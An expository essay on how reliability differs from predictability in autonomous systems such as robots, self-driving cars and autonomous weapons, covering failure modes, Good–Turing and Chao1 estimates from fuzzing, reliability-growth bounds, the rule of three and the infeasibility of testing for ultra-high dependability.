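# Technical predictability and reliability in autonomous systems that can fail in many ways

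## What reliability and predictability each measure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Examples include aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars, warehouse robots and some air-defence weapons. Reliability is how rarely such a system fails under stated conditions. Predictability is how well someone can say beforehand what the system will do in a given situation, including when and how it will fail.

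Reliability and predictability tend to go together, but a system can have one without the other. Everyday speech hardly separates them. People call a car dependable if it seldom breaks down and never does anything strange. Much of the effort to distinguish them comes from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where a Group of Governmental Experts has spent years trying to agree on what such weapons are and what limits they need. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, brought the distinction into those talks. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), then argued that autonomous systems can fail rarely and still fail unpredictably, because they can fail in so many ways.

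### How often a system fails

A failure occurs when a system does not do what its makers or users intended. Engineers distinguish failures from faults. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes how faults spread through a circuit and then through the system, and can become failures. A cracked solder joint is a fault, but it does not become a failure if it never has to carry a signal.

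A failure mode is a distinct kind of failure, with its own trigger and form. For example, a delivery robot might freeze whenever snow hides the kerb and also mistake shop windows for open doors. These are two failure modes, and fixing one does not fix the other. A system has wide failure modes when it can fail in very many different ways.

Reliability takes no account of kinds. For a system that does separate jobs, let p be the probability that a single run ends in failure. The reliability over one run is then 1 − p, and over n runs, if each run is independent of the others, it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that works continuously, engineers use the failure rate λ (lambda), the number of failures per hour of operation. If λ stays constant, the chance that the system gets through a time t without failing is

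R(t) = exp(−λt)

The formula is exponential because, in any short time dt, a share λ·dt of the machines still working will fail, so R falls at a rate proportional to R itself. If a delivery robot fails on average once in 1,000 hours, λ is 0.001 per hour. Its chance of finishing a ten-hour shift without a failure is exp(−0.01), or about 99%. Its chance of lasting the full 1,000 hours is exp(−1), or about 37%.

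Treating λ as constant means assuming that the robot's chance of failing in the next hour is about 0.1% whether it left the factory this morning or has already run for a year. Its time in service therefore doesn't help predict when it will next fail. Tyres and batteries, by contrast, fail at a higher rate as they wear, so a mechanic can use the mileage to estimate roughly when they will go. With the constant rate, a company that sends out 500 robots on ten-hour shifts can expect about five failures a day but can't predict which robots will fail or at what hour. Nor can it use λ to predict what the failures will look like, since a robot with a single failure mode and a robot with thousands of them can have the same λ.

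The failure rate also does not measure harm. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* points out that a reliable system can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable. For example, a train that stops at every sensor glitch fails often but injures nobody.

### The Red Cross distinction

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A system can carry out its function reliably without anyone being able to predict the effects, and it can fail often even when people understand its general behaviour. The ICRC considers reliability a concern with any complex machine, but predictability a particular problem with autonomous ones.

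In a statement to the UN expert group in March 2019, the ICRC (2019) glossed reliability as "likelihood of failure", but a footnote defined it as knowledge of how consistently the machine will function as intended. By the footnote's definition, running more tests on a weapon would improve its reliability without changing the weapon, because observers would know more about it. The August report removed knowledge from the definition of reliability and kept it in the definition of predictability. This seems right, because a machine has a failure rate under given conditions whether or not anyone has measured it, while predictability always involves someone making predictions.

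The August report also distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense, knowing the outcome of switching the system on. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine that goes off whenever more than a certain weight presses on it is highly reliable, and its process is easy to describe, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. Some loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, circle an area until they detect the signal of an enemy radar and then dive on it. Their users know this process but not which radar the weapon will hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

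Someone can also know the outcome without knowing the process that leads to it. The ICRC compares a system that learns by trial and error to a drop of water that lands on top of an unmapped mountain. The drop will end up in the lake below, but nobody can predict its route or when it will arrive.

The landmine in the ICRC's example works exactly as its designers intended, and the harm it does to civilians depends on where people happen to walk. The broad sense of predictability therefore covers more than failure. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) also uses a broad sense, defining predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, and it notes that the problem can concern correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. This breadth suits lawyers, because a commander who cannot foresee the consequences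 of an attack will struggle to comply with the laws of war, and the ICRC went on to call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. An engineer who wants to know how a machine will go wrong needs a narrower definition.

According to the ICRC, reliability and predictability depend on the environment, how the system interacts with it and how complex the task is, as well as on the system's design. A robot that behaves predictably in one place may not do so in another. The definition of reliability therefore includes the words "under stated conditions", since a failure rate measured on dry pavements is a poor guide to the rate on ice.

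### Holland Michel's three kinds of predictability

Holland Michel's (2020) study of military AI, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes three kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or, for machine-learning systems, on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate an autonomous system's individual actions on a mission. Predictability of outcomes is how well they can anticipate the effects of using the system.

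A drone that searches for damaged vehicles after a flood is technically predictable if it found 95% of the vehicles in trials and finds 95% of them over the flooded town. It can still have low operational predictability if it plans its own route and its operator can't say whether it will fly up the valley or over the ridge. Outcomes are separate from both, and include what the rescue service does with the pictures and whether the drone's noise panics someone on a roof.

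Predictability of outcomes is close to the ICRC's broad sense, but technical predictability has no close counterpart in the ICRC's scheme. Knowing the process means understanding how a machine works, whereas someone could establish technical predictability by comparing two sets of results without knowing how the machine produced them. This makes technical predictability the most measurable of Holland Michel's kinds of predictability.

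It also puts technical predictability very close to reliability, though Holland Michel explicitly distinguishes the two. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) adopted his distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, when they compiled definitions for an expert panel on trust in autonomous systems. They wrote that reliability is the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and that predictability differs from it because "failing could be predictable". Elsewhere in the glossary, they define reliability as a capacity that an AI system has demonstrated through its previous performance. Combined with Holland Michel's definition, this gives a workable distinction in which reliability is how well a system has performed and technical predictability is whether its performance in use matches that record.

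### Rate, occasion and form

Suppose a system fails on 30% of its runs both in tests and in use. It is technically predictable, because its performance matches its tested performance, but it is unreliable. Cases like this show why Holland Michel needed two terms. A system can also become less technically predictable by improving. If it failed 10% of the time in tests but fails 2% of the time in use, its performance no longer matches the test record. Few users would complain, but a planner who had set aside spare machines for a 10% failure rate would have set aside too many.

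Suppose a delivery robot failed on 2% of trips in testing, always by stopping short of the door. In use it also fails on 2% of trips, but now it sometimes stops in the middle of the road, and once it followed a child into a school. If "performance" means the failure rate, the robot counts as technically predictable, even though these new kinds of failure surprised its owners. Reading "performance" to include the kinds of failure as well as their number fixes the definition, and it fits what Holland Michel went on to say about failure modes. But then comparing two percentages is no longer enough, and technical predictability becomes harder to measure, though ease of measurement was part of its appeal.

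An observer may want to predict at least three things about failures: their rate (how often they happen), their occasion (on which runs and in which circumstances they happen), and their form (what they look like). Let F stand for a failure, x for everything the observer knows about the circumstances of a run, and k for a particular failure mode. The rate is P(F), the overall probability of failure. Predicting the occasion means knowing P(F | x), the probability of failure given those circumstances, and it succeeds to the extent that this probability is near 0 for some runs and near 1 for others. Predicting the form means knowing P(k | F, x), the probability that a failure in those circumstances will be of mode k.

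A system's failure rate can be predictable even when its individual failures are not. For example, two robots might work in a town where heavy rain falls on 2% of trips. One fails on every trip in heavy rain and on no other trip. The other fails on 2% of trips in any weather, with no pattern that anybody has found. P(F) is 0.02 for both. A dispatcher who reads the weather forecast can avoid nearly all of the first robot's failures by keeping it indoors when heavy rain is expected. For the second robot, P(F | x) remains 0.02 whatever the dispatcher checks, so the only way to avoid its failures is to stop using it.

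Predicting when a system will fail is different from predicting how it will fail. Suppose a robot fails in rain. If it switches itself off each time, a dispatcher can plan to send a van to collect it. If it switches off on one wet day and reverses into traffic on the next, the dispatcher can still predict when it will fail but can't prepare for the failure, because its form varies.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for this variety by defining predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate certain indicators, such as performance and safety, at different levels of detail. The finest level might concern a single user's query to a single system, and the coarsest might concern the direction of the whole field of AI. The rate of failure belongs toward the coarser end because it describes many runs together, while the occasion of a particular failure belongs at the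 finest level. An insurer who covers ten thousand robots may need little more than the rate, but a pedestrian in front of one robot needs to know whether that robot is about to fail.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research for the UN talks, describes predictability as neither static nor universally measurable, and ties it to users' capacity to understand the system as well as to the surroundings. An engineer who knows that low sun blinds a robot's camera can foresee failures that look random to the shopkeeper who hired the robot. Calling a failure unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who could not have predicted the failure and what that person knew. A manufacturer can foresee some failures that an operator cannot, and there are others that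 no one can foresee.

The same summary describes a puzzle about responsibility that Spazian and colleagues call the paradox of "known unknowns". It may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical problem that they could not specifically anticipate. Yet they know that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge might itself be a reason to expect harm, even if nobody can tell when or how it will happen. The commander knows that the rate of failure is above zero, but does not know the occasion or the form. Whether that amounts to foreseeing the harm is a hard legal question, and it would not arise if predictability were a single quantity.

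### Four combinations

A machine can be reliable or unreliable, and its failures can be predictable or unpredictable, which gives four combinations. Household machines include examples of all four.

| | Failures mostly predictable | Failures mostly unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A wall clock that runs for a year or more, then slows and stops when the battery is flat | A laptop that works for months, then one day freezes, loses a file or refuses to start |
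| **Unreliable** | An old car that will not start on cold mornings | A worn-out printer that jams, smears or drops a page, with no pattern anyone can find |

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. The clock's owner knows exactly how it will fail, but can predict when only to within some months. The old car is the clearest of the four cases because its owner knows how often it will fail, on which mornings and in what way, and can book a taxi the night before. In *Predictable Software*, Candea applied the same idea to computing, arguing that a dependable system may fail, provided that it does so in well-understood and controlled ways. Holland Michel's argument concerns systems like the laptop, which are reliable but unpredictable. The laptop's good record gives its owner almost no help in preparing for a failure.

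Not everyone separates the two terms this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), whose metrics cover AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, treats predictable failure as one of four dimensions of reliability, a scheme it draws from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. "Reliability" there means something like the whole set of reasons for relying on a machine. The ICRC does the reverse and treats reliability as the narrower concept. The choice matters little as long as the frequency of failure has its own name. If "reliability" covers both how often a system fails and how predictably, a seller can cite a low failure rate as proof of "reliability" and leave the buyer to assume that the failures will also be of a familiar kind.

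### "Wide, inevitable and unforeseeable"

Holland Michel followed his study of predictability with *Known Unknowns* (2021), a study of data in autonomous systems. It argues that these systems need data from their surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to build and test them. Such data are hard to collect in war, so the systems will not always perform as they did in testing and will be liable to failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In UNIDIR's (2021) announcement of the report, he put this more strongly, saying that all complex weapon systems fail but autonomous systems are unique in that "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

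Holland Michel grants that all complex weapon systems fail, so "inevitable" failure cannot be what makes autonomous systems unique. The failures also cannot be "unforeseeable" in every respect, because calling them inevitable already forecasts a rate above zero. On a sensible reading, nobody can foresee when a failure will occur or what form it will take.

The argument depends mostly on the range of possible failures being wide, and there is a plausible reason why it would be. Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Each can arise in many ways. Smoke may hide half a vehicle, mud may cover the lens, an enemy may put out a decoy, or snow may fall when the development data included none, and several of these may happen on the same day. Hidden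 interactions among a system's own parts, or between autonomous systems, can add feedback loops that no single component would produce.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States adds that when designers move mental tasks from people to machines, they enlarge the system's "failure surface" in ways that engineers do not yet understand well. Military organisations have long relied on human training and common sense to prevent certain failures, so they never had to list them. For example, a human driver does not need to be told not to follow a parade into a lake. If a machine is driving, somebody has to think of that possibility and test for it, and the list of such possibilities has no obvious end.

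This argument concerns how autonomous systems interact with their environment. UNIDIR's announcement gives no count of failure modes and no comparison with ordinary machines, so "unique" looks too strong. Software can fail chaotically without being autonomous. Candea describes conventional software that does so when conditions differ from what its programmers expected. One module receives a strange input, and its output and memory use become erratic. Neighbouring modules then run short of memory or receive wrong inputs, and the problem grows as it spreads.

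Autonomous systems do not necessarily have many ways to fail, either. The ICRC observes that a weapon can be very simple in design and still highly autonomous in choosing its targets, and a landmine has only a few ways to malfunction. It also says that engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, because the sky is less varied than a street. The range of possible failures seems to grow with the complexity of the machine, its task and its environment. Holland Michel's claim therefore fits a robot navigating a contested city much better than it fits a landmine.

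## Why rare failures can still be failures nobody has seen

Holland Michel's argument depends on how many ways a system can fail, and a failure rate contains no information about that number. Suppose a system has N failure modes, and let pᵢ be the probability that a run ends in a failure of mode i. If no run fails in two ways at once, the failure rate per run is the sum

P(F) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

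Nobody can work out the number of failure modes, N, from the overall failure rate, because many different sets of probabilities have the same sum. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from one mode with that probability, from ten modes at 1 in 100,000 each, or from a million modes at 1 in 10 billion each.

N also depends on how people sort failures into modes. If a delivery robot stops short of the door once because of snow and once because of glare, an engineer could count one mode by appearance or two by trigger. The calculations below put two failures in the same mode if a single repair would prevent both, because that is the most useful way to count them for testing and repair.

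### Two systems with the same failure rate

System A has one failure mode, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run. System B has 10,000 failure modes, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million per run. Both systems fail on one run in 10,000. Suppose engineers test each system on a million runs, record every failure and make repairs only at the end.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in a million runs | 100 | 100 |
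| Different modes among them | 1 | usually 99 or 100 |
| Chance that the next failure is of a new kind | practically 0% | 99% |
| Failure rate after repairing every mode seen | 0 | about 1 in 10,100 |

In system B, each mode has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in a million runs (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000). The engineers will therefore see about 100 of the 10,000 modes, and they will seldom see the same one twice. A hundred failures make 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a mode, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5. The chance that all 100 failures come from different modes is about 61%.

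The 9,900 modes the engineers have not seen account for 99% of B's failure rate, so repairing the hundred they have seen would take a lot of work for an improvement no customer would notice. A somewhat longer test would not help much either, because the engineers would need about 69 million runs to see even half of B's modes.

Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, made the same comparison for self-driving cars. He assumed that a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each comes up once in 100 million miles, so testing will reveal each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each comes up once in 100 billion miles, and testing will reveal only 1% of them. Fixing that 1% lengthens the average distance between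 surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

The engineers who test system B don't know that N is 10,000. They can still estimate how likely the next failure is to be new, using a formula that carries the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n is the number of failures seen so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

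U = f₁ / n

The estimate works because the next failure is much like a report picked at random from the 100. The chance that a randomly picked report is the only one of its kind is f₁/n. The next failure is compared with 100 other reports instead of 99, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

For system A, f₁ and the estimate are both zero. For system B, the estimate is 100% if all the failures differ and 98% if two of them match, and the true figure is 99%. The method can be less accurate for other systems. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 100 failures, that means a typical error of up to about 8 percentage points, which is still easily small enough to tell A from B. The engineers have to wait to repair faults until they finish counting, because a repaired mode can't appear a second time.

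Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought this estimate and related ones from ecology into software testing. It deals with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether any of them breaks it. Böhme compares the tester to an ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the behaviour it triggers in the program is its species. The ecologist will catch the common species many times and miss many rare ones. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species already caught contain almost all the available information about the species not yet caught.

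In his worked example, he ran a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library that many browsers use. He defined a species as a path through the code, together with whether the input crashed the program. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new species was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had come up exactly once, which lowered the estimate to about 8 in 10 million. AFL had found no crash, so any crash would have been a new species, and the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. The time since the last discovery, which a tester might use instead, could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds.

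Estimating how many kinds remain is much harder than estimating how likely the next one is to be new. Böhme uses a formula from ecology called Chao1, which also takes account of f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If S is the number of kinds seen so far, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

For libjpeg-turbo, the formula gave an estimate of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours but 5,408 after a week, by which time AFL had found 5,392. For system B it would be nearly useless. If two of the 100 failures share a mode and the rest all differ, the formula gives about 4,850 modes. With two such pairs it gives about 2,400, and with none it requires dividing by zero. B's engineers can be confident that almost all its failure modes are still unseen, but they have very little idea how many there are.

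Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found reasonably low bias. But the estimators assume random sampling, whereas AFL favours inputs similar to those that have recently triggered new paths through the program. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk in fuzzing of this kind. The estimates also cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and may not apply if users supply a different mix, a problem known as distribution shift.

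### A limit that depends on the number of faults

Good–Turing requires recorded failures to count. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit that requires only the initial number of faults and the amount of testing or use since then. A fault here is a mistake in the software, and each fault corresponds to one failure mode.

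Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per run, and suppose that engineers repair it the first time it does so. The chance that the fault is still there after T runs is exp(−λT). If it is still there, it adds λ to the system's failure rate, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

c(λ) = λ exp(−λT)

The engineers do not know λ, so they look for the value that makes this contribution as large as possible. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

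dc/dλ = (1 − λT) exp(−λT)

which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that point, the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If λ is much higher than 1/T, the engineers have almost certainly found the fault already. If it is much lower, the fault may well remain but hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, at a fault that one would expect to cause a single failure in T runs. Since no fault can contribute more than 1/(eT), N faults together can contribute no more than

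N/(eT)

After a million runs, the limit is about 1 failure in 2.7 million runs for a system with one fault and 1 in 270 for a system with 10,000 faults. Engineers would have to test the second system for 10,000 times as long to get the same guarantee.

The limit of 1 in 270 is much worse than system B's actual failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 because the formula assumes the worst-case value of λ. After 100 million runs, however, T equals 1/λ for every fault in B, so the limit equals B's actual failure rate, which is still 37% of the original. Bishop and Bloomfield also describe a more extreme case, in which a program has infinitely many faults, each with an infinitely small rate, so testing and repair would never improve it.

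Their derivation rests on three assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others.
- The mix of inputs stays the same, so each fault's rate is constant.
- Engineers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that breaking these assumptions often matters less in the long run than one might expect. If a bad repair introduces a new fault, the same reasoning applies to that fault from the day it appears. If engineers need to see d failures before they can diagnose each fault, the limit rises by a factor of d. In an experiment with programs that contained 31 known faults, most of the observed times to failure were better than the limit, but one was far worse because a correction had introduced a new fault. The recorded reliability of telephone switches was sometimes more than ten times better than the limit, but it fell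 after long use, apparently when new installations exposed the software to different conditions.

The assumptions are harder to justify for machine learning. An engineer who corrects a line of code knows what has changed, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original failure. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining a self-driving car's network might not even fix the original failure. He suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system handles most of the steps from camera input to steering. If he is right, knowing N would not guarantee that failures become rarer.

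### How wide real failure spaces are

System B is hypothetical, and it is unrealistic for all 10,000 of its failure modes to be equally rare. Evidence from ordinary software shows that programs do contain many rare faults, but their rates differ enormously. In a classic 1984 study of IBM software, Edward Adams found that a small share of the faults caused most of the failures customers encountered, while a large share were so rare that any one customer would probably never encounter them.

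In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. They propose that program structure produces something close to this distribution. This is plausible because a program may have to take a particular turn at many successive branches before it reaches a fault. The probability of reaching the fault is then a product of many factors, and products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution.

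Fuzzing results also suggest a wide spread of rates. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that a tester with twice as many machines can find all the known bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines again. This is what one would expect if fault rates were spread across many orders of magnitude, so that each doubling reaches a few slightly rarer faults. In System B, by contrast, doubling the testing would nearly double the number of modes found until the engineers had seen a good part of the 10,000.

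This case is better than system B. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) calculated that if fault rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the remaining failure rate is proportional to 1/T, where T is the amount of testing, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate. The engineers keep finding new kinds of failure, but less and less often. A system can therefore have very many failure modes and still respond well to testing.

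Autonomous systems probably also have many more failure modes than a program that reads images. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists about twenty things that could make an autonomous weapon fail, including jamming, coding errors and poor training of its users. Twenty causes can combine in 190 pairs. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical self-driving car with 100 subsystems whose makers have already fixed the simple problems, leaving failures that arise when six subsystems interact. Six subsystems can be chosen from 100 in about 1.2 billion ways. Most of those combinations presumably cause no trouble, so this is the number of places where a failure mode might exist, not an estimate of N.

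N may also grow after the system is built. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that designers can never foresee every situation an autonomous system will meet, partly because people will later invent new things and take the system to places its designers did not consider. A robot tested in 2015 might have avoided bicycles very well but never been tested with rental scooters lying across the pavement.

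Koopman proposes that the situations a self-driving car meets on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that huge numbers of rare situations together pose too much risk to ignore. Some involve strange objects, and others are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary ones. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a movable pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data may contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs but too few examples of that difference.

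If the tail is heavy enough, the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing may stop producing useful improvements before the car is safe. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman wrote only that a heavy tail "could" make this cycle inadequate. He is more confident in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch. He regards their use of remote human assistants as an admission of defeat. This suggests a heavy tail but doesn't measure it. A company would also need remote assistants if its cars had a few dozen failure modes that its engineers couldn't fix.

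Direct measurements of heavy tails in driving concern the size of deviations from normal driving, not the number of kinds. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) analysed the movements of human-driven and autonomous vehicles and found that large deviations are much more common than a bell curve would predict. A power law with one or two parameters fitted both the everyday deviations and the rare, dangerous ones. This shared formula might mean that some dangerous swerves are just larger versions of familiar ones.

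### When rare failures are familiar

A system that rarely fails can still fail mostly in familiar ways. Suppose a system C also fails on 1 run in 10,000. One mode causes 90% of its failures, and 1,000 much rarer modes, each occurring on 1 run in 100 million, cause the other 10%. A million test runs would produce about 90 failures of the common kind and 10 others, nearly all different. The Good–Turing estimate would be about 10%. System C has over a thousand failure modes, but nine times out of ten its next failure will be one its engineers already know well. Failures are unfamiliar when unseen modes account for a large share of the failure rate, and a large N does not guarantee that they do.

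A thorough test can also come close to exhausting the possibilities. In Böhme's week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, AFL found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach, and the last six days added only about two percentage points. But an image-reading library has a narrow job, and AFL could try nearly a billion inputs in a week, far more than the number of times anyone could drive a car around a city.

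If the engineers repair every failure mode they have seen in system C, its failure rate falls by about 90%, to roughly 1 in 100,000. The remaining failures are much harder to anticipate, because they will all be of kinds the engineers have never seen, unless a repair was faulty. Something similar happens to any system whose makers diligently fix what they find, so a record of well-understood failures may be a poor guide to what will go wrong next.

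For this reason it helps to track new kinds of failure separately. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends that self-driving car companies count only events that reveal something missing from their requirements or understanding of the world, not ordinary design defects. If such surprises occur every hour during testing, the company should expect about the same rate when it first puts the cars into service. If none has occurred in hundreds of thousands of hours, the company can reasonably expect them to be rare. Koopman adds that this works only if people are actively looking for surprises, since one that does no immediate harm is easy to dismiss.

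Failures with unfamiliar triggers may still have familiar effects. If each of system B's 10,000 failure modes had its own trigger but they all ended with the system switching itself off, its engineers would almost never have seen the cause of the next failure, but they could still prepare for the shutdown.

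## What testing can show about failures not yet seen

The Good–Turing estimate needs recorded failures, and engineers testing a reliable system may not have any. A test without failures still puts an upper limit on how often the system can plausibly fail. That limit covers all failure modes together, including those nobody has thought of, but halving it requires a test twice as long.

### The rule of three

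If a system fails with probability p on each run, its chance of getting through n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean test would be a remarkable piece of luck, so engineers can rule out values of p that would require too much of it. By convention they draw the line at 5% and solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

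p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, engineers who see no failures in 1,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The 95% means that a system with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The probability that this particular system is below the limit also depends on how plausible the different rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%.

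*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the rule as very accurate for large n and traces it to medical statistics in the early 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons. If a surgeon has performed an operation 50 times without a disaster, that record doesn't show the operation is safe, because it is compatible with a risk of up to 6%.

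The limit applies to the combined rate of all failure modes, however many there are. Systems A and B from the previous section both fail on 1 run in 10,000, so each has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. If either does, the engineers would correctly conclude that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

People can easily misuse the rule by adding up several limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the pessimism. If a company tests ten components n times each without a failure, adding the ten limits gives 30/n. But the chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests depends on the sum of the ten failure rates, so the clean record as a whole limits that sum to about 3/n.

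### One failure in a billion hours

If a system runs continuously with failure rate λ, its chance of running T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of 3/T on λ, with 95% confidence. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that figure with the same confidence, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need 34 years.

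The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

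Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether engineers could reach the target sooner by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to about 0.08% over six stages of repair, and a straight line fitted the logarithm of the probability fairly well. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If the line continued that far, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

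A system that handles only one input a minute is easier to test, because a computer can feed it inputs much faster than it would receive them in use. Even at 1,000 times the normal speed, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Testers could then calculate an extremely low failure rate from three rates high enough to measure. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

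Testing the independence assumption at very low failure rates runs into the original problem that the test would have to be impractically long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than calculated, but a 100-year test would probably not include one.

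### What a clean test adds to prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence can revise. If an observer starts out regarding all values of λ as equally plausible and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive a further t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the observer should put the probability of another 1,000 clean hours at 50%. The probability is about 95% for another 53 clean hours and about 1 in 1,000 for another million.

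A more optimistic observer will get a higher estimate of reliability, but mostly because of the beliefs they held before testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests a system for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has even odds of surviving a million hours only if they essentially believed that from the start.

They found that the other kinds of evidence they considered also fell short of justifying such a belief. If a company has used a development method n times and produced an ultra-reliable system every time, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of failure, far above a target of one in a billion. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but it can't show that the specification matches the world.

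Repairs are also a problem, because there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad one can make a program. Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in the new version seems to come only from running it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

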